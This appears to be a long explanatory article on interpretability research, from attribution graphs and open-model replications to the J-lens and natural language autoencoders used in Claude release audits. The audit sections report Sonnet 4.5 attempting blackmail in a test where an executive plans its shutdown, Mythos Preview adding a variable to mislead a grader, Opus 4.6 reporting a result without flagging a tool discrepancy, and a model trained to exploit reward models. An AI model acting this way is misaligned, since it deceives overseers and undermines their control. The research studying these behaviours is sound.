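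Other features are too narrow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders produced less general features. Narrow features make it hard to tell whether two prompts share a mechanism, since the same step may involve different features each time. When Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the shared groups were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

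Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically by comparing each feature's calculated influence on another with the effect of removing it from the original model. The two measures gave fairly similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. When the researchers made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 out of 1. The differences grew quickly over further layers, and larger transcoders predicted the size of the effects less accurately. A larger transcoder can therefore reconstruct a model's activations better without describing its mechanism more faithfully.

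The case studies used looser tests. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, and they tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues add that their technique guarantees the predicted result for some features close to the change. They consider changes in the model's output the best evidence, so the answers "Sacramento" and "habit" are stronger evidence than the percentages on the diagrams.

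The work is also slow. Anthropic told TIME that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

### What frozen attention leaves out

The method takes the attention patterns from the original run, so a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. In many cases, the reason for the attention pattern is the most important part.

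For example, Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, not that the model chose the word because it had followed "Aunt" before. Elhage and colleagues had explained this mechanism, the induction head, in two-layer models in 2021, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a regression here.

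They had the same trouble with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to features on the text of option B, and doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. They found three features by hand that respond to the correct option, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role. But they could only guess how the features direct the model's attention, a step the Chinchilla study had analyzed in Chinchilla's "correct letter" heads. The newer method is better at following facts and concepts through the MLPs, but worse at explaining how a model answers multiple-choice questions, the one behavior for which Chinchilla held the record.

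Attention also matters in some of the published cases. In the opposites example, the features for "opposite" affect the answer partly by changing which tokens attention heads attend to, and the attribution graph leaves out this effect. Researchers have since proposed an extension that also traces attention.

### More depth in a probably smaller model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Lindsey and colleagues call Anthropic's "lightweight production model", probably has fewer parameters than Claude 3 Sonnet. This is an inference from Haiku's place below Sonnet in Anthropic's model tiers, since neither model's size is public and the two belong to different generations.

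If the inference is right, there was no progress between the two studies as measured by model size. But the 2025 study explained much more, because it connected concepts in the prompt to the answer and tested those connections on the original model.

Despite the gain in depth, an attribution graph covers only one prompt, while the GPT-2 small circuit covered a whole family of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues want to describe circuits that hold for every input, using the fixed weights between features, but they found most of these weights hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a strong weight between them even if they are never active together. For addition, they avoided this problem by considering only the features active on sums, and most of the connections then made sense.

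### Replications on open models

Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers could only try the method on open ones.

In June 2025, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reported a test of circuit tracing on a GPT-2 small behavior that other researchers had already analyzed. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones, whatever the starting year is.

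The interpretability company trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, which reached 59 percent token accuracy. The company built a graph for the prompt about 1711, selected the most influential features and calculated which years each would promote for every possible starting year. Many features were clearly relevant, and finding them did not require the elaborate experiments of the 2023 study.

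Some features fit the known mechanism less clearly, however. One of the most influential mainly promoted years above 60 regardless of the starting year, so it would favor 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another had an effect only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use in this task. Goodfire suggested that choosing features from a single prompt may have included irrelevant ones, and that judging each feature in isolation may hide how they work together. The test shows that the method can find parts of a known mechanism, but a reader with only this graph might have concluded that GPT-2 uses a collection of special cases instead of a general comparison.

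Anthropic also released an open-source library for making attribution graphs. Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built it through the company's Fellows program, and *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presented it at a workshop in November 2025. The library works with Neuronpedia, a website where people can make graphs without running a model themselves.

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode reviewed the replications in a report, the *Circuits Research Landscape*. By then, users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. The library first supported Gemma 2 2B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and later Qwen3-4B.

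The Dallas result replicated in Gemma 2 2B. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". It also had shortcuts from Dallas to Austin, as Haiku did. In Llama 3.2 1B, researchers found features that mark where a clause ends. The model uses them to interpret fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" may be the object of "changed" or the subject of the next clause. Changing these features changed how the model continued the fragment.

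The basic method works outside Anthropic, on models from several developers. But Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that behaviors in these small models are often less interesting than those in Haiku, and that in many graphs the error terms blocked the important paths. They also doubt that the addition table found in Haiku fully explains how the model adds. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. A transcoder learns to reproduce activations with a few features at a time, and nothing in its training preserves such a shape, so it can break a smooth structure into many separate cases. The graph will then look like a table even if the model is doing something more general.

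The computation and storage needed to train transcoders partly explain why the open models were so small. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a leading AI chip in 2025. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. The model is 4.5 times larger, but the training takes 18 times as much computation because it uses more features and more text. The number of parameters in the transcoder also rises roughly with the square of the number of layers, since each feature can write to all later layers. Saving the activations of every layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama for 1 billion tokens takes over 130 terabytes.

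Simpler transcoders that treat each layer separately need less compute, and the joint report found them worse but not dramatically so. Other researchers have looked for ways to connect features with less compute. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies models of up to 9 billion parameters, more than twice the size of Qwen3-4B. Its method records the activations of SAE features on many inputs, then uses regression to predict each later feature from as few earlier ones as possible. This gives one circuit for a whole task instead of one per prompt. On a benchmark of circuits between model components, it was about as accurate as methods that estimate the effects of interventions, and it used much less compute. But Yin and colleagues describe the result as a map of dependencies, not a measurement of each connection's causal effect.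 Two features may rise and fall together without either affecting the other, so these circuits cover larger open models but give weaker evidence about mechanism than the swap from Texas to California gives for Haiku.

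## 2025 to 2026: frontier Claude models examined at release

Claude 3.5 Haiku was a lightweight model. By early 2026, Anthropic's researchers were also using interpretability tools on its most capable models before release, to find out why a model had behaved oddly in testing. Anthropic reports such testing in a system card, the safety document it publishes with a new model. On a loose reading of the measure, the largest model with a mechanistically understood behavior was therefore now a frontier model, although Anthropic does not publish these models' parameter counts.

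These audits need internal evidence because a model may recognize a safety test without writing anything about it, although some models do write that they suspect one. A safety test puts a model in an invented situation and records what it does. If the model recognizes the test, its good behavior may not carry over to real use.

In 2026, Anthropic's researchers published two methods intended to read such unwritten content from the residual stream. One produces a ranked list of words, and the other a few sentences of English.

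### Words the model could say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for internal representations that a model can put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, gives every token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream at each layer. Pushing the residual stream slightly along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to say "spider", immediately or later in the text.

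To find these directions, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change at one point spreads through the rest of the network. Let h(ℓ,t) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. A small change to it also changes the final layer's residual stream at that position and at later positions t′. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, each expressed per unit of the original change. Its average over positions and a thousand prompts is

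J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final,t′) / ∂h(ℓ,t)], with t′ ≥ t.

The average matters because the effect on any single prompt depends on what the model happens to be doing with a concept there. To read an activation h from layer ℓ, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own final steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h)).

Here norm is the usual rescaling, W_U gives the logits, and softmax converts them into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(ℓ) and applies the final steps directly. It works well in the last layers but is less reliable in earlier ones, where the model represents concepts differently.

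Typically about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of all combinations of so few directions the J-space. It accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in the model's activations. (The paper's title refers to a theory of consciousness from neuroscience, but one can judge the experiments without it.)

### Swapping one concept for another

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" contains neither the word "spider" nor the answer, but "spider" ranked high in the readout at intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step prompts, such swaps produced the answer that fits the new concept 70 percent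 of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves, by a median of about 17 percent, so the model appears to use the intermediate concept before it has the answer. If the first swap instead changed the answer directly, because the "spider" direction contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

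A second check compared the J-space with everything outside it. The researchers built a representation of each concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept. Only about 10 to 15 percent of the representation's variation lay in the J-space. Swapping that part changed the answer as intended on 61 percent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 percent for swapping the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-space values fixed, the success rate fell to 6 percent. This is good evidence that the J-lens finds representations the model uses, and not only words that correlate with them.

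Some tasks do not depend on these representations. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's representations. Asked what language the passage was in, the model said French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The model must also represent the language in some form that the swap does not change, so the J-lens shows only part of what a model uses. Gurnee and colleagues cannot yet predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

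The swaps also fail often. In a broader test, the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in prompts that each asked for a different fact about them, such as a country's capital or language. The model gave the answer that fit the replacement in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Number swaps failed most often, perhaps because the direction for a number's token does not match the way the model represents that number.

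### A blackmail test of Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the J-lens to a safety test of Sonnet 4.5, ten months after the model's release in September 2025. In the test, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival" ranked high in the readout, as did "fake" and "fictional".

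The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words related to testing and artificial scenarios. They ran six versions of the test 30 times each, with and without this change. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent. The model attempted blackmail in none of the 180 unmodified runs and in 13 of the 180 modified ones. In most of the other modified runs it still declined on ethical grounds, so recognizing the test was only one cause of its good behavior.

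Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts this interpretation in his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, which Anthropic invited. Removing the direction for "fake" may just stop the model from writing the word, and a model that has not written "this is a test" can't build on that sentence in the rest of its reasoning. The intervention could therefore change behavior by changing what the model writes, and reveal little about an unwritten belief. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, even in the 29 percent of runs (about 52 of 180) where it did not mention a test.

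A case from the Opus 4.5 system card has no such complication, but it also has no intervention. An auditing agent told the model to search for anything it was curious about, then returned invented search results claiming Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up research progress instead. The words "fake", "injection" and "fraud" ranked high in the J-lens readout within the false results. This suggests that the model had classified the results as a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate an AI system. Nanda wrote that he would not have thought of this explanation.

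### Activations described in English

The J-lens can name only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it doesn't show how the words in its list relate to each other. Anthropic's other method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), produces whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published in May, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to work as a pair. An NLA rebuilds an activation as a sparse autoencoder does, but from English text instead of a list of feature strengths.

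The first model, the verbalizer, is a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's vector, and writes four or five short descriptions. The second, the reconstructor, is another copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the descriptions and tries to produce the original vector. If h is the activation, z the text and AR the reconstructor, training minimizes

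L = E‖h − AR(z)‖².

The researchers trained the reconstructor with ordinary regression and the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, rewarding the verbalizer more for texts that led to a smaller error. Their NLAs explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

This objective does not require the text to be true or readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalized the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting point. To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their order or translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of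 the words.

The summaries are also a source of bias. The prompt asked Opus 4.5 what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each text, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge is a leading question. The suspicions and plans described in an NLA's output may therefore come partly from this wording as well as from the activation.

NLAs also invent details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. The researchers found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighboring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. The researchers could check only claims about the input text. Claims about what the model suspects or intends, which auditors care about most, have no text to be compared with.

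### Findings from the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview audits

Anthropic's researchers used NLAs in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before the prompt's only obvious cue, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, references to the language the model would answer in appeared early, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

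The researchers suspected the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is a practical success, but it explains only where the behavior came from, not how the model identified a language and switched to it.

In a second case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and later went back to its own result. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's answer.

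It is harder to determine whether the model meant to hide the discrepancy. References to deception appeared in the NLA's output only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive. In a similar scenario from the same audit, Gurnee and colleagues found the word "hiding" in the J-lens readout before the wrong result arrived. They attribute this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. A suspicious word in a readout may therefore come from the model's instructions rather than from an intention to deceive.

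Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the Claude 3.5 Haiku rhyming experiment on Opus 4.6. At the line break after "grab it", the NLA's description referred to a rabbit. They rewrote the description to refer to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the method succeeded only about half the time. Replacing the activation outright had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on Haiku at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

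A test with rewards gave better evidence that a description can capture more than the next word. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and converted the change into an activation as before. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. The edit did not name an odd number, so it could not have worked simply by promoting one. But the setting is artificial, and the result does not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

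This experiment followed up a finding from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. In one training task, Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a variable, "No_macro_used=True", to its script. The NLA's descriptions referred to a grader and presented the variable as a trick to mislead it, though the model's written output contained no such reasoning. The published example is a readout from Mythos Preview, while the causal test was on Opus 4.6. It is still not known how Mythos Preview arrived at the trick, or whether the reasoning in the description caused it.

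### Unspoken test recognition in 16 evaluations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for test recognition more systematically in Opus 4.6. They collected transcripts from seven alignment and nine capability evaluations. For each transcript, they had the NLA describe the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's response. An automated grader judged whether each description referred to a test. It agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 descriptions. A transcript counted as showing recognition if at least one of its 50 descriptions referred to a test.

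This rule makes the measure sensitive to rare errors. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, the rule would flag about 5 percent of transcripts. As a control, the researchers applied the same procedure to 50 ordinary coding sessions within Anthropic. It flagged two (4 percent), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of these 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. But the NLA can also miss recognition. On the blackmail evaluation, it detected recognition less often than the model stated it, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. Even in tokens right next to the written statement, the NLA found no sign of recognition.

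Nobody can directly observe what a model suspects, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. On all six evaluations they tested, the rate rose when they pushed the model's activations toward those on a prompt that said it was being tested, and fell when they pushed them away. They also had Claude rewrite prompts from 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. The rate fell or stayed the same on each, though some of the differences were within the noise. These checks support comparisons between conditions but, as the researchers point out, do not show that a rate of 20 percent means the model suspects a test 20 percent of the time.

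### Many variables, few algorithms

In his commentary, Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and puts the J-lens in the first group. NLAs also belong in the first group. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs show what an activation encodes at one point, but not how representations combine across layers or what algorithm the model runs.

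Two results from the J-space paper go somewhat further. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1 percent of attention heads in the middle layers that copy J-space content most strongly and accurately. They then inserted a concept such as "lightning" into the activations on a user's message and asked Sonnet 4.5 whether it detected an implanted thought. Removing these heads cut the rate at which the model named the right concept from 54 to 9 percent. Removing random heads from the same layers did not reduce the rate.

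In the other result, Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the J-lens readout at successively later layers. Activation patching confirmed that these were the layers where each value mattered. This identifies the steps of a simple algorithm, but not how the network adds 4 and 17 or doubles 21.

The table sorts the main results by the kind of understanding they support.

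| Claim | Best evidence from these models | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Naming what a representation stands for | J-lens words and NLA descriptions, in many cases | A reliable way to recognize false descriptions |
| Locating the components that matter | Heads that spread J-space content in Sonnet 4.5 | The components that compute this content |
| Describing the algorithm | Order of steps in Opus 4.5's arithmetic | How the model carries out each step |
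| Tracing one prompt | The answer 491 in Opus 4.6 | Evidence that the account holds for other tool calls |
| Predicting the model on new inputs | Swaps that redirect 70 percent of two-step answers | A way to predict which tasks depend on the J-space |

Most of the release audits' findings belong in the first row, and some include an intervention showing that the representation can influence the output. By this standard, the 2022 GPT-2 small circuit is still a fuller explanation of a behavior than anything in the audits of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview.

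### Usefulness or a full explanation

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues argued that researchers should judge interpretability by how much it helps with concrete tasks rather than by how close it comes to reverse-engineering a whole model. Finding the faulty training examples behind Opus 4.6's language switching is a success by this standard, even though nobody traced the mechanism.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a more controlled test of usefulness. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that its developers had deliberately trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models prefer this. AI agents had to find out why the model behaved this way. Agents with an NLA could do so without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The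 NLA helped agents explain the odd behaviors but not find more of them. The explanations also depended on the layer, and those from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model did not mention reward models.

Nanda judges the J-lens by the same practical standard. He expects it to suggest explanations that an auditor might not have considered, but also to produce many false positives, and he would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation. He counts it as an advantage that the J-lens needs little computation, since it seems to work well with only ten short prompts. An NLA needs far more. Training one for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, and it generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes.

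The argument for still pursuing mechanisms is that such tools can miss things. A verbalizer is a large network that nobody understands, and it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. A model with a hidden trigger for bad behavior may be unable to put the trigger into words, although mechanistic methods can detect it. Gurnee and colleagues add that a well-practiced harmful behavior might run outside the J-space, as continuing a Spanish text does. An auditor can investigate signs of deception in a readout but can't rule deception out when there are none. That would require knowing which computations produce the behavior, which is closer to what Ameisen and colleagues want from circuits that hold for every input.

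These case studies all come from Anthropic. OpenAI also published a dictionary for a frontier model, GPT-4, but it did so as research, more than a year after the model's release. At Google DeepMind, Nanda wants to build a J-lens for auditing Gemini but has not yet published an analysis that uses one.

Nanda and two junior researchers have repeated the main J-lens experiments on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The central findings held up, but one check gave a less clear result than it did in Sonnet 4.5. On some two-step prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so those prompts give weaker evidence that the model reasons in two steps.

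## 2025 to 2026: open-weight models from 405 billion parameters to trillions

Unlike Anthropic, developers of open-weight models publish their models' sizes, and since 2025 researchers have studied several that are much larger than Chinchilla. DeepSeek R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, has 671 billion parameters, almost ten times as many as Chinchilla. But R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, about half as many as Chinchilla.

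### Features in DeepSeek R1

In April 2025, Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presented two sparse autoencoders for R1, the first public ones for a model of this scale. Goodfire trained one on R1's activations on general reasoning problems and the other on its activations on math problems. Judging by the file names on their download page, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, both cover only layer 37. Some of the features correspond to behavior typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking, where the model abandons one approach and tries another.

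Goodfire's more surprising results came from steering R1. Researchers usually amplify a feature from the first token of a model's response, but in R1 steering worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". More than 95 percent of R1's English reasoning starts with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects such openings were so common in training that the model treats them as part of the prompt.

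Steering a feature too strongly also had an unexpected effect. A feature labeled "Answer Quickly" shortened R1's reasoning over a limited range of strengths. Above that range, the model returned to its original behavior, and its output became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire had not yet investigated how common either effect is or what causes it.

These experiments show that some features can influence what R1 writes, but they do not explain how R1 comes to backtrack or stop thinking. R1 therefore extends the record to 671 billion parameters only if naming a feature and steering with it count as understanding a behavior.

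### How Llama tracks what a character believes

A month later, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, explained one behavior much more fully in Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. They wrote short stories from a template. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, and "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains, because neither character knows what the other did.

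Their proposed algorithm has four steps:

1. The model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, which records only whether it came first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "beer", the model stores the IDs of Bob and the bottle together with the ID of the drink.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, copies of their IDs reach the final position. Attention matches them with the stored pair and retrieves the ID for "first drink".
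4. In later layers, attention uses this ID to find the first drink in the story, and the model copies the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. In each, the model copies the same information to two places, and attention at the later place finds the earlier one by matching the copies. An induction head is simpler because it relies on an earlier head that copies information about a token only to the next position.

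The best test of the algorithm involves an answer that is wrong for both prompts. Suppose one story's first drink is "beer" and its second is "coffee", and the correct answer is "coffee". In another story, the correct answer is "tea", the first drink. Prakash and colleagues patched the residual stream at the final position of the tea story into the coffee story. If that activation contained the word "tea", the model should output "tea". If it contained only the ID for "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the coffee story and output "beer". In the 70-billion-parameter model, patching any layer from 34 to 52 consistently gave "beer", and patching layers after 56 gave "tea". The ID therefore comes first, and the model replaces it with the word somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

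Patching a whole vector also moves everything else that the vector contains. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Prakash and colleagues therefore searched for a small set of directions that carry the ID and exchanged only those:

h_new = W h_c + (I − W) h_o.

Here h_o is the vector from the original story, h_c is the vector from the other story, and the matrix W keeps only the part of a vector along the chosen directions. The answers changed in the same way, which links the effect to a much smaller part of the activation.

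Prakash and colleagues also studied stories in which one character can watch the other. They replaced the model's activations on the sentence "Carla cannot observe Bob's actions" with activations from a story in which she can, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Patching that sentence alone worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question alone worked after layer 31. In between, only patching both together worked. A lookback would produce this gap, since the two copies have to match while attention uses one to locate the other. They are less sure what the model retrieves in this step, but think it is probably the ordering ID of the character being watched.

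### The evidence at 405 billion parameters

Prakash and colleagues repeated all the main patching experiments on Llama 3.1 405B, using 80 stories for each, and concluded that it uses the same mechanism as the 70-billion-parameter model. The evidence for the larger model is causal and tests a specific algorithm, but it is less detailed because they left out the search for small sets of directions, which would have taken too much computation.

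Llama 3.1 405B has fewer total parameters than R1 but, because it is dense, about eleven times as many active ones. It is the largest model of published size so far in which researchers have tested an algorithm for a behavior by intervention. It has almost six times as many parameters as Chinchilla, and the account of its behavior covers the process from the story to the answer, while Chinchilla's covers only the last stage.

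The behavior is narrow, however. The experiments used only stories that the model had answered correctly. With three characters, three objects and three drinks, none of the three models tested could consistently solve the version in which characters watch each other. Preliminary tests suggested that the 70-billion-parameter model used the same steps on BigToM, an existing collection of more varied stories. But the directions that carried the IDs were quite different there, so an auditor could not simply look for the directions found in the template stories.

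The task also did not require a model of this size. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with 14 billion parameters, answered 96 percent of questions correctly when the characters could not see each other and 91 percent when the story said who could see whom. Llama 3.1 405B scored 88 and 97 percent. Patching results for Qwen also agreed with the proposed mechanism.

### Circuits made of neurons

Prakash and colleagues mostly worked with whole activation vectors at particular positions. Researchers need smaller units to identify which parts of a model compute those vectors. SAEs and transcoders provide such units, but researchers have to train them for each model, and they leave part of the activations unexplained. In 2026, several groups returned to MLP neurons, which most researchers had abandoned because so many seemed polysemantic.

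In a recent model, a neuron takes the vector x that enters the MLP and computes

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),

where g and u are two trained vectors and SiLU is a function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The factor with g acts as a gate. The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a third trained vector that never changes. The MLP's output is the sum of these contributions from all its neurons.

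Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the coordinates of the MLP's output, where the contributions of many neurons are already mixed together. When they used the activations *a* instead, the circuits they found were about 100 times smaller.

They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should continue with "like" and not "likes". To find the important neurons, they held the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values for each prompt, so that one backward pass through the network could estimate every neuron's effect. They then kept the neurons with the largest estimates and replaced the others with their average activations. If m is the model's preference for the right verb form, the circuit's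 score is

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none),

where m_none is the preference when all the neurons have average values. With invented numbers, a full model at 4.0, a baseline of 0.5 and a circuit at 3.8 would give 3.3/3.5, or 94 percent. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score, and their circuits were as small as those made from SAE features.

The circuits also did well on a completeness test, which removes the circuit and checks that the rest of the model loses the behavior. This test is easier than the one on which the GPT-2 small circuit did badly, because Arora and colleagues removed only one set of components, the whole circuit.

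Arora and colleagues studied Lindsey and colleagues' question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, along with similar questions. They found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the answer. Their circuit supports part of the Claude 3.5 Haiku result without a replacement model, although the model they studied has only 8 billion parameters.

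### Cammarata's claim about neurons

On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata made the most ambitious claim, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped establish the opposite view as a co-author of *Zoom In*, the 2020 study that introduced superposition. He later started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically.

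The best-known example in *Zoom In* is an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, and rounded shapes suppress it. These cases support his view better than the cats and cars alone, because the old description would not have covered a pool table. Olah and colleagues had also listed cat legs, where the V shape is less obvious. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of the essay on October 30 clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

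Cammarata also reinterprets the InceptionV1 circuit in which information about cars seemed to spread over several dog neurons. Olah and colleagues had suggested that the network stored this information there for later layers to recover. Cammarata reports that no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

He attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect related cases, and then cases related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might think that "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

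Superposition and recursive generalization can both give a neuron several meanings. Superposition combines them almost arbitrarily, whereas in recursive generalization each new meaning is related to something the neuron already detects, so a researcher has a chance of finding the connection.

Cammarata's most direct evidence comes from retraining image models. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. When he retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, he judged 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller models had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, where larger models had separate neurons for different kinds of car. If lack of space caused superposition, one would expect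 the smaller models to combine unrelated concepts, but they did not.

### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

The headline figures for language models compare 2023 with 2026. Two of them, both for GPT-2 XL, come from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, and the others come from the essay.

| Model and year | What researchers counted | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
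| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | A written description predicted the neuron's activity well | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | The neuron had one main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | The pole had one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

In the 2023 project, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron. A language model then predicted, from the description alone, how active the neuron would be on each token of other passages. The 1.7 percent are the neurons whose predictions scored above 0.7, which corresponds to about half of the variation in activity. Cammarata calls this the project's most generous measure. A neuron with a single clear meaning would still have failed if GPT-4 had described it badly.

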